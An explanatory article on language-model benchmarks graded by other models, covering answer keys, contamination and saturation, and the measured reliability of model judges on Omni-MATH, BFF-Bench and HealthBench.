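# Language model benchmarks scored by other models: how they replace the answer key and how far their results can be trusted

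## From answer keys to verdicts by a model

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use to measure and compare what language models can do. In most benchmarks, someone writes down the right answers beforehand, and a program counts how many of the model's answers match. In a growing number, a second language model helps run the test. It may decide whether an answer is right, choose the better of two answers, or play a customer in a simulated conversation. The tested model's score then depends partly on the second model, which makes mistakes of its own.

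### How an answer key works

*Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional benchmark as a set of prompts, a set of expected outputs, and a scoring function that compares a model's output with the expected one. The expected outputs are the answer key. The designers fix them before testing, so whoever runs the benchmark doesn't have to judge the answers.

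*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical item from its benchmark, which asks how many complex numbers satisfy the equation z⁵ = z̄, where z̄ is the conjugate of z. The correct answer is E, the last of five options. The prompt tells the model to write its chosen letter five times in a row so that a program can easily find the answer, and the key is "EEEEE". Each question yields a score between 0 and 1. LiveBench averages these scores within each task, then averages the task scores within each category, and finally averages the category scores.

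The scoring function, or matching rule, can accept an answer that is written differently from the key. Another LiveBench item asks for an integral, and the key is −sin(7)sin(8x) − cos(7)cos(8x) + tan(5x+1). The answer tan(5x+1) − cos(7−8x) is the same function written more briefly. A character-by-character comparison would reject it, so LiveBench uses SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, to check whether the two expressions are equal. For programming tasks, LiveBench runs the model's code against test cases. In all these examples, the adjudicator, meaning whatever decides the outcome of a test item, is an ordinary program.

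Until recently, benchmarks were normally scored against an answer key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, and 40.7% used it for all of the scoring. A language model acted as a judge in 17.1%, and was the only scorer in 3.1%. Because the review stops at 2024, the last two figures probably understate how often judges are used now.

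### Why keys gave way

Many requests to language models have no single right answer. White and colleagues concede that their method cannot handle a request such as "write a travel guide to Hawaii". For such requests, older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE use a reference text as the answer key and count the words and phrases that an output shares with it. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that these metrics do poorly on open-ended tasks. A good guide to Hawaii may share fewer phrases with the reference than a bad one does.

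Contamination is a separate problem, which affects questions that do have a right answer. Designers publish benchmarks on the internet and developers train models on text from the internet, so a model may have been trained on the test questions. Chen and colleagues distinguish exact contamination, where the training data contains the same item, from syntactic contamination, where it contains a reworded version. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether the reworded case should count, because recall and reasoning are hard to tell apart from outside. *Static Benchmarks Are Broken*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, points to sharp falls in scores on two well-known tests, MMLU and GSM8K, when someone reorders the options or rephrases the question without changing its meaning. Memorisation would produce such falls, but so would sensitivity to wording, and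 the falls alone are not enough to tell which is the cause.

On some benchmarks, all the best models score nearly the same. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, the differences between their headline scores were tiny and, as Lambert remarks in *Lecture 12*, did not settle which one to use. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is across 60 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the first and fifth best scores by its standard error to get a ratio R, then computed an index exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Twenty-nine benchmarks scored 0.7 or higher, which they class as high saturation.

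That count depends heavily on one setting. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of test items in the error formula, instead of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. For a benchmark with 1,000 items on which the top model scores 95% and the fifth-ranked model 93%, the index is about 0.89 with their setting and about 0.03 with the usual formula. In their sensitivity check, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band under both formulas, although the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The ranking therefore deserves more trust than the figure of 29.

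Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with closed answers and 31 with open ones. A benchmark's age and number of items predicted saturation better than answer format did. Switching to free-form answers, which often means using a model as judge, therefore does not seem to delay saturation.

Answer keys also contain errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports a manual check of part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, that found a non-negligible share of faulty items. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. But in May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow.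 According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set.

Finally, some tasks have become too hard for people to label at a reasonable price. For a recent test of AI systems on research mathematics, the organisers paid expert graders to spend two days at Harvard checking the proofs. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* quotes one participant calling the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task". The Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that some correct proofs were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. The graders accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to patch, and some proofs were borderline.

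A program can still grade answers to problems that have an exact formal statement. Epoch AI has assembled 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a checker for the formal language Lean verifies each submitted proof. But someone must first translate each problem into Lean, and a correct proof of a mistranslated problem would pass. Epoch AI had an AI system translate 18 of the 68 and warns that errors may remain.

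### What a model can take over

Benchmarks differ widely in how much they leave to the judge, a language model that evaluates another model's output. The judge decides least in matching. People still write a correct answer for each question, now called a reference answer, and the judge decides only whether the output agrees with it, as in Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. The judge decides more when it uses a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often with points attached. It decides whether the answer meets each criterion; in HealthBench, physicians wrote the criteria. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, as in the early benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

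Li and colleagues write all such judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result, which may be a score, a ranking or a selection. The formula assumes that the candidates exist before the judge sees them, which is not the case when a model takes part in the test itself. A simulated user is a language model that plays the person talking to the system under test, such as the customer in τ-bench. A simulated environment is a language model that generates the consequences of the system's actions, such as how a crisis develops after a decision. An error by either one changes what the tested system has to respond to, and even a perfect scoring rule applied afterwards cannot undo that.

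Models can also help settle disputes over the answer key. In DeepFact-Bench, the models being tested can revise the key. The following sections present cases in roughly this order, from a model that compares two answers to models that help decide what counts as correct.

### New questions or a new adjudicator

The designer of a "dynamic" benchmark can replace the questions or the method of scoring the answers, and discussions often confuse the two. New questions address contamination, but they don't help score a task such as writing a travel guide to Hawaii, which has no answer key. A model acting as judge can score the travel guide, but it offers no protection if the model being tested has trained on the prompts, as it may have if they have been public for two years.

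LiveBench shows that a benchmark can keep its questions new without using a model as a judge. Every question has an objectively checkable answer. The questions come from recent sources such as mathematics competitions, news articles, film synopses and paper abstracts, along with harder versions of older test items. Each update replaces about a sixth of them, so the whole set changes roughly every six months, and the newest questions stay private for a month. *Position* (2026), which analyses the benchmark's leaderboard, describes the same design two years later, still without a judge, but with 58 models and seven categories instead of six.

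White and colleagues avoid model judges because such judges make mistakes and tend to favour their own answers and long answers. Formatting and tone also sway human voters. As evidence of bias in model judges, White and colleagues compare LiveBench with Arena-Hard, which uses GPT-4 as judge. Two versions of GPT-4 did substantially better on Arena-Hard than on LiveBench. The two benchmarks also use different questions, so the gap is suggestive at most.

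White and colleagues also ran a direct test in which GPT-4 Turbo graded its own answers and those of Claude 3 Opus to competition mathematics and logic puzzles, without seeing the key. Its verdicts were wrong in 10% to 46% of cases, depending on the task. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo scored 38% by the key and 68% by its own judgement. White and colleagues call the study preliminary, and both models are long out of date, so the error rates are not a guide to current models. The reasoning behind the test is less dated. A judge that cannot solve a problem may be unable to tell whether someone else has, unless the solution is much easier to check than to find or the judge has the right answer. The second exception is why judges are given reference answers.

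Keeping the answer key limits what LiveBench can measure. Olympiad problems require proofs, and no program can grade a proof in ordinary prose, so LiveBench removes some formulae from a finished proof and has the model put them back in the right places. Its instruction-following tasks require a summary or a story about a news article, under constraints such as a word limit. LiveBench scores only whether the response meets those constraints, so a dull or inaccurate summary can get full marks.

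### Reliability, validity and circularity

A score is reliable if repeated measurement gives much the same result, and valid if it measures what its users say it measures. Bean and colleagues use the term construct validity for the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about an ability, and found that only 53.4% of the papers they reviewed offered any evidence of it. GSM8K, for example, tests multi-step mathematical reasoning with school word problems scored by exact match. The problems may not represent that ability well, and exact match may not correctly measure performance on them. Papers on model judges vary in how they use these terms. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for example, treats the validity of a judgement as one component of reliability.

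A judge can be reliable without being valid, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) test for this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* by editing answers in two ways. A good judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone, and change it when a minimal edit alters that quality. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first test scored 0.319 on the second. Comparing a judge with human labels may not reveal this problem, since a simple classifier that read only surface form reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public collections. A good result in one setting also doesn't show that a judge will do well in another, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues for assessing judges separately in each use.

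A check on a model's verdict is circular when it depends on the same model or a similar one. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with search systems in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. They used Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to label how relevant a document is to a query. When Umbrela reordered the results of systems from a 2024 competition, the results improved according to human labels. But when Umbrela also did the scoring, twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, while the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

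*DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on automatic evaluation of reports, notes that a shared underlying model or a similar prompt can cause this without anyone intending it. To guard against it, the paper tied its evaluation to source documents and used a different model family. This combination withstood one test designed to expose the weakness.

### Measuring agreement with a judge

Meta-evaluation means testing the judge itself, usually against human verdicts or verdicts known to be correct. The obvious statistic is the share of cases on which judge and human agree, but it can make a judge look much better than it is. Suppose a judge and a person each grade the same 100 answers as follows.

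| | Person passes | Person fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 83 | 7 |
| Judge fails | 7 | 3 |

Each passes 90% of the answers, and they agree on 86%. But two raters who each passed 90% at random, paying no attention to the answers, would both pass 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1), and so would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa subtracts that chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

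Kappa here is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If each rater had passed half the answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

Kappa does not separate a judge's errors on good answers from its errors on bad ones. If the person's verdicts are correct, the table gives the judge's sensitivity, the share of good answers it accepts, as 83 out of 90, or 92%. Its specificity, the share of bad answers it rejects, is 3 out of 10, or 30%. This judge would do little harm on a test where nearly every answer is good, but it would be close to useless for catching bad answers.

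Some meta-evaluations check only whether the judge ranks whole systems in the same order as people do. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of conversational systems in which the rankings matched perfectly, while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the metric. Errors on individual answers can cancel out when a system's scores are averaged, but they may not for a new system whose answers differ from those used to test the judge.

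## Omni-MATH: a model decides whether two answers match

In *Omni-MATH*, the judge only has to decide whether a model's final answer matches the reference answer. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) collected the 4,428 competition problems from official contest pages and from Art of Problem Solving, a website where users post solutions, and had graduate students check the answers. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 60.5%. By January 2026 the leading models scored around 85%, and it was no longer clear how many of the lost points came from the models' own mistakes.

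### Extraction and equivalence

Matching requires extracting the final answer from a response that may contain pages of working, then deciding whether that answer is equivalent to the reference answer.

The model card for *Omni-Judge*, the judge that Gao and colleagues released with the benchmark, gives an easy example. The problem asks for the smallest positive integer n for which √(100+√n) + √(100−√n) is an integer, and the reference answer is 6156. The tested model's thirteen-step solution ends with 9216. Omni-Judge returns the extracted answer (9216), a verdict (FALSE) and a short justification. A program could compare the two numbers once 9216 has been extracted.

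*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) gives a much harder example. The problem is to find the smallest possible sum of min(aᵢ, 2i−1) for i from 1 to n, where a₁, …, aₙ are the numbers 1 to n in any order. The reference answer is the sum of min(n+1−i, 2i−1) for i from 1 to n. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered ⌈n(n+1)/3⌉, which is n(n+1)/3 rounded up to a whole number.

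The two are equal. When n = 3m, 2i−1 is the smaller number in the first m terms of the sum, so these terms are 1, 3, 5, ..., 2m−1, and they add up to m². The other 2m terms count down from 2m to 1 and add up to m(2m+1). The total is 3m² + m, which is n(n+1)/3. The sum splits in the same way for other values of n, and the rounding matters only when n has a remainder of 1 when divided by 3.

Judging whether the two answers to this problem are equivalent takes a short proof. Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer, and its stated reason was that only one of the expressions contained a ceiling function. GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-5, accepted the answer. Its justification cited GPT-5's working, which contained the reference sum and then simplified it.

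### Matching by rules

Gao and colleagues used a judge because the final answers came in too many forms for fixed rules, although they also released a subset on which rules work. Later measurements support the decision. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on a harder set of problems. A simple change of unit, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours", can cause a wrong rejection. These rejections became more common as the answering models got stronger, which is a problem for a benchmark meant for the strongest models. The study treated verdicts from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, as correct, and a comparison of 1,000 of them with human verdicts gave a kappa of 0.93.

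The results depend heavily on the checker's setup. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes an audit in which four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten but still correct answers. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or larger. Changing only the method of extracting answers can move scores on MATH, an older mathematics benchmark, by up to 10 points.

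Many evaluations now combine a program with a judge model. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a program first compares the answers to search questions with a list of accepted answers, and the judge checks only the ones that don't match. This lets the judge accept correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. The judge cannot lower the score, so its mistakes either inflate the score or leave it unchanged.

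The prompt also defines "equivalent". Under one prompt in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), the judge should accept a number that matches the reference after rounding to one decimal place, so 6.69 counts as 6.7. The prompt's writer chooses this tolerance, and a stricter one would lower scores.

### How Omni-Judge learned to grade

For the main results, Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and gave it the problem, the reference answer and the tested model's solution. Graduate and doctoral students graded 100 solutions by hand, and GPT-4o's verdicts matched theirs on 98.

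*Omni-MATH* also introduces Omni-Judge, a free alternative to GPT-4o for grading answers. According to the *Omni-Judge* model card, it started as Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and was trained on 17,618 of GPT-4o's verdicts. It agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of about 2,200 new cases. It agreed with people on 86% of the 100 hand-graded solutions, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 92%.

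The larger test is circular because it treats GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, and Omni-Judge was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. Gao and colleagues justify this by citing GPT-4o's score of 98%, which was measured on the same 100 solutions. The model card shows that Omni-Judge's agreement with GPT-4o varied with the model under test, from 82% on answers by Llama 3.1 70B to 96% on answers by Mathstral 7B. If a judge's error rate varies with the model it grades, it can rank models in the wrong order.

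### The audit of the problems

A mathematician on Ballon's team read all 4,428 problem statements twice. The team edited 647 of them (14.6%), for example to repair formatting or restore missing information, and tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for comparison with an exact answer. Of the tagged problems, 115 require a proof, 61 depend on an image, 54 require an estimate, and 25 are broken, for instance because the statement is empty or contains the solution. Some problems carry more than one tag. The revised benchmark is called Omni-MATH-2, and removing the tagged problems leaves 4,181.

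On the tagged problems, a judge can follow its instructions and still produce a meaningless score. The reference answer to a proof problem may be just "Yes, proven". The original contests scored estimates by how close they were. One of GPT-5's estimates would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points, but the judge marked it wrong because it was not the exact number.

Another problem is to find the perimeter of "the figure shown", but no figure is included. GPT-5 replied that it needed the diagram, as it did for 28 of the 61 image problems. Ballon and colleagues confirmed by hand that the necessary information was missing. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies as incorrect, and Omni-Judge marked 27. These verdicts are hard to fault, because a request for a diagram is not equivalent to a reference answer such as 23, and the scoring allowed only "correct" and "incorrect". Ballon and colleagues recommend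 allowing other outcomes, such as abstention and partial credit. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), a later paper that uses Omni-MATH, drops the problems that depend on a figure, along with those whose answer describes a family of solutions.

### Two judges, two rankings

Ballon and colleagues then had five leading models answer the 4,181 clean problems and both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini grade every answer. Switching the judge from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini changed the ranking and moved Gemini 3 Pro up to first place. The table gives each model's score under Omni-Judge minus its score under GPT-5 mini, in percentage points, for four tiers of difficulty.

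| Model | Tier 1 (easiest) | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.5 | −3.9 | −5.7 | −6.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | −3.1 | −4.7 | −5.9 | −9.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −3.3 | −4.7 | −8.7 | −12.0 |
| GPT-5 | −2.3 | −2.0 | −1.6 | +2.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −1.5 | −1.4 | +1.1 | +3.9 |

Ballon and colleagues conclude that the judges disagree more as problems get harder. The table supports this clearly for the first three models. For GPT-5, the gap between the two judges' scores is the same size in the easiest and hardest tiers but has the opposite sign. These gaps can also hide disagreements, because those in opposite directions cancel. GPT-5's overall score was almost the same under both judges, even though they disagreed on 338 of its answers, about 8%.

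Two mathematicians examined an apparently random sample of 100 of those 338 disagreements to see which judge was right. In 14 cases the dataset was at fault, with 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers and three badly posed problems. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases, mostly because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. Some of its mistakes were elementary, such as rejecting a fraction that differed from the reference only in how far it was simplified.

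The 96.4% is a share of the disagreements only. If it holds for all 338 of them, after excluding the same proportion of dataset errors, there were about 280 wrong verdicts, affecting just under 7% of GPT-5's answers. That error rate is still large compared with the differences between leading models.

One problem with a faulty reference answer asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn−1 divides m²+n². The reference lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 answered with a general condition, m²+n² = 5(mn−1), which covers every solution. GPT-5 mini marked this wrong because it had been prompted to treat the reference as correct, while Omni-Judge marked it right, but for bad reasons. So the better judge can do worse when the reference is wrong. Ballon and colleagues did not check the reference answers systematically, so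 nobody knows how many more are faulty.

### Do models outgrow their judge?

The title of the paper by Ballon and colleagues makes a general claim: benchmarks saturate when the model gets smarter than the judge. Part of this is simple arithmetic. Suppose a judge accepts a share s of correct answers and also accepts a share f of wrong ones. A model that is right with frequency a then scores

a·s + (1 − a)·f

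The highest expected score is s, the judge's sensitivity. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers (s = 0.90) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05), a perfect model scores 90% and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 81.5%, so the true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.5. The models stay in the correct order as long as s and f are the same for all of them. Since the two judges ranked the five models differently, at least one judge's error rates must have varied from model to model.

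The word "smarter" is harder to defend. GPT-5 mini is a weaker model than GPT-5, yet it was right in nearly all the audited disagreements over GPT-5's answers. It had the reference answers, so it did not need to solve the problems itself. Comparing GPT-5 mini with Omni-Judge also doesn't isolate competence, because Omni-Judge is older and smaller, had a different prompt, and was limited to 300 output tokens (word fragments). That limit leaves little room to work out whether a ceiling formula equals a sum.

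The audit covered only disagreements between the judges, so the 3,843 answers to clean problems on which they agreed went unchecked. If 2% of those shared verdicts were wrong, there would be about 77 more errors. On the clean problems, the mathematicians audited only GPT-5's answers. GPT-5 mini belongs to the same family, so it might share some of GPT-5's mistakes or favour its style.

Judges of very different strength can make the same mistake, as both did with the missing diagrams. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared two judges, an 8-billion-parameter model and the much stronger GPT-5.5, with a rule-based checker, and both showed the same one-sided pattern. Most disagreements between GPT-5.5 and the checker came from errors by the checker or defective reference answers. But GPT-5.5 also accepted responses that stopped mid-reasoning and never stated an answer. In all, it wrongly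 accepted about 4% of the responses it graded, including these unfinished ones. Adding more judges does not necessarily help, because averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out.

One way to avoid the blind spot is to test the judge on cases whose correct verdict is known in advance. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) did this with 114 constructed answers to MATH problems, including exact copies of the reference, different answers, empty answers and numbers off by one. The judge, a small open model from OpenAI, got 113 right, but only 14 of the 114 were variants in notation, like the ceiling formula. *Mask-Proof* (2026) gives better evidence on such variants. Two experts labelled whether pairs of formulae were equivalent, and a larger open model from OpenAI matched their consensus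 in 96.8% of cases.

The most direct evidence on what lowers scores comes from physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on six benchmarks. The physicists attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to grading and 19 to the model. Of the 95 grading errors, 88 came from two benchmarks that use rule-based checkers. One checker gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

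The study included two benchmarks where a language model took part in the original grading and the physicists could count the grader's errors. Of 120 rejections on these benchmarks, they attributed seven to grader errors and 104 to faulty questions or references. Repairing the questions and references would therefore have helped far more here than using a better grader. For these two benchmarks, the physicists audited only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so they could not catch wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

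### When the judge cannot answer the question

Omni-MATH always gives the judge a reference answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested what happens without one. For their BFF-Bench (the Business and Finance Fundamentals Benchmark), finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. A typical question is how a lease affects a company's accounts. Six models answered these questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the older benchmark MT-Bench. Three people graded each of the 1,200 responses, and the researchers left out the 14% on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

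Five of the six models then served as judges. The experts had also graded the judges' own answers, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had not. The table shows Cohen's kappa between judge and experts when the judge graded one response at a time.

| Judge | Judge could answer: no reference | Judge could answer: expert reference | Judge could not answer: no reference | Judge could not answer: expert reference |
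|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, agreement on questions the judge could not answer was close to chance. Those questions may also be harder to grade for other reasons, but an expert's reference restored much of the agreement on them, so most of the problem must have been that the judge did not know the answer. Comparing figures within each half of the table is safer than comparing them across halves, because the halves contain different questions and kappa depends on how many responses are correct.

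Letting the judge write its own reference did not help. On questions GPT-4o could not answer, its kappa was 0.13 with its own reference and 0.16 with none. References helped only when they were correct. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with expert references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own verified answers, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. A wrong reference was worse than none because it led judges to reject correct responses. Krumdick and colleagues also found faulty references in an existing benchmark, MT-Bench, where 15 of the 40 reference answers written by GPT-4 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

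The judges in this study date from 2024, and current ones can answer many more questions. The responses were also long, and experts failed any that contained an error, which is stricter than matching a final answer. Still, the study helps explain what happened with Omni-MATH. A correct reference makes up for much of what a judge doesn't know, but the judge must still be able to work out whether the answer is equivalent to the reference, and Omni-Judge couldn't do that with the ceiling formula.

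### Replacing the judge

One possible remedy is a newer or larger judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, from July 2026, tested how much this helps. It compared four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model. Most of the data were pairwise comparisons with human verdicts, so the results apply to answer matching only by analogy.

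Only one upgrade, from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, gave a reliable improvement. It raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of comparisons designed to mislead judges, and by a smaller amount on a sample of votes from the public website Chatbot Arena. Later increases in size gave no statistically reliable gain, and no MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before it. No judge came first on every dataset, and on PandaLM, a third collection, the largest Qwen3 model did slightly worse than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%).

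Asking the same judge several times also helped little. The smallest Qwen3 model tended to repeat its mistakes, so its score on LLMBar rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

Changing the judge also makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. If a model scores higher under the new judge, readers can't tell why from the score alone. The new judge may be more accurate, have a different bias, or fail on a different part of the benchmark, or the software that reads its verdicts may handle them differently. In the results of Ballon and colleagues, switching from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini would have raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the hardest problems by 12 points and lowered Kimi K2 Thinking's by almost four, even though the models' answers stayed the same.

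Models sometimes keep the same ranking when the judge changes. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on hard mathematics problems under several judges. Gemini 3 Flash came first every time, although its score ranged from 59.6% to 69.2%. This is weak evidence about close rankings, because there were only three models and one was clearly ahead. To compare scores from before and after a change of judge, researchers need the new judge to regrade the old answers. They also need a sample of human verdicts to tell whether the new scores are more accurate.

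## HealthBench: a model applies criteria written by physicians

In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, the judge works from a rubric instead of a reference answer. A group of 262 physicians in 60 countries wrote the rubrics, which list criteria for grading answers to 5,000 health conversations. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a later medical benchmark, puts the total at 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. The judge, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

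### From criteria to a score

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a good answer should not do. The judge model receives the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and returns "met" or "not met". Each criterion requires a separate call, so grading one answer can take 10 to 20 calls, according to the documentation of Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public reimplementation.

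*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. A clinician writes that a haemophilia patient's blood pressure is still dropping after treatment for a bleeding joint. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The tested assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not say to call for help. It earned 7 points for mentioning fluids. It also lost 10, because an answer "meets" a negative criterion when it has the fault described.

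The score for one conversation is

score = (points of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points available)

which here is −3/25, or −0.12. Under the official procedure, which *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out, single conversations can have negative scores. Only the mean over all conversations is clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping can hide how badly a model does. A chart from OpenAI gives GPT-4o exactly 0.0 on HealthBench Hard, which could stand for any average of zero or below.

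Small departures from this formula change the scores. Ravichandran and colleagues' pseudocode divides by the positive and negative points combined and clips each answer's score separately. Under that rule, a perfect answer to the haemophilia question would score only 25/35, while the assistant's answer would rise from −0.12 to 0. They report 0.68 on HealthBench Hard for their company's assistant, against 0.46 for GPT-5. If they used the printed rule, the two figures are not comparable.

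A judge's mistake on one criterion can greatly change the score of a single answer. Suppose a rubric has criteria worth +10, +5 and −8, and the last describes a harmful statement. An answer that meets the first and third criteria scores (10 − 8)/15 = 2/15, or 0.13. If the judge misses the harmful statement, the answer scores 10/15, or 0.67. Averaged over 5,000 conversations, that one mistake would raise the overall score by only about 0.01 percentage points. But a judge that regularly misses one kind of harmful statement will overrate every model that makes it.

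### How OpenAI checked the judge

OpenAI had physicians themselves apply 34 of the criteria to model answers. These "consensus criteria" cover important behaviour, such as recognising an emergency, and apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one criterion applied to one answer. Most cases had verdicts from two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

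The measure of agreement is macro F1. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physician shared, and recall is the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the judge also gave. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". It matters because a judge that always returned "met" would match 77% of the physicians' verdicts. Its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" but 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 would be about 0.44.

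GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and OpenAI concluded that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on open medical models, scored each physician in the same data against the others who had graded the same case and got 0.672, slightly below GPT-4.1. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, found the opposite when it checked its own judges on 52 of the English conversations. The judges scored between 0.667 and 0.674, while the physicians scored 0.728 against one another.

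### What matching a physician shows

A judge cannot agree with two physicians who disagree with each other, so physicians' disagreement limits how high a judge can score. A rough calculation puts this limit well above GPT-4.1's 0.709, although Borgohain and Mariathas attribute that score mainly to the limit and not to a weakness of the model.

Exactly two physicians grade 94% of the cases, and this calculation assumes that two grade every case. The physicians agree on 77.5% of cases. On the rest, any verdict matches one physician and contradicts the other. A judge that always followed the physicians when they agreed would therefore match 77.5% plus half of the remaining 22.5%, or about 89%, of individual verdicts. A judge that matched only 77.5% of verdicts, the rate at which the physicians match each other, would have to contradict both physicians in about one in seven of the cases on which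 they agree.

The same assumptions give a macro F1 of about 0.68 for the physicians, close to the measured 0.672, and up to 0.86 for a judge that never contradicts a verdict the physicians agree on. GPT-4.1's score is much closer to 0.68. A judge can therefore score as well as a typical physician and still give many verdicts that both physicians would reject.

A judge can also agree well with people just by grading consistently. In MedHELM, another medical benchmark, a jury of models agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed with each other (intraclass correlations of 0.47 and 0.43). Borgohain and Mariathas attribute this to more consistent grading rather than better judgement.

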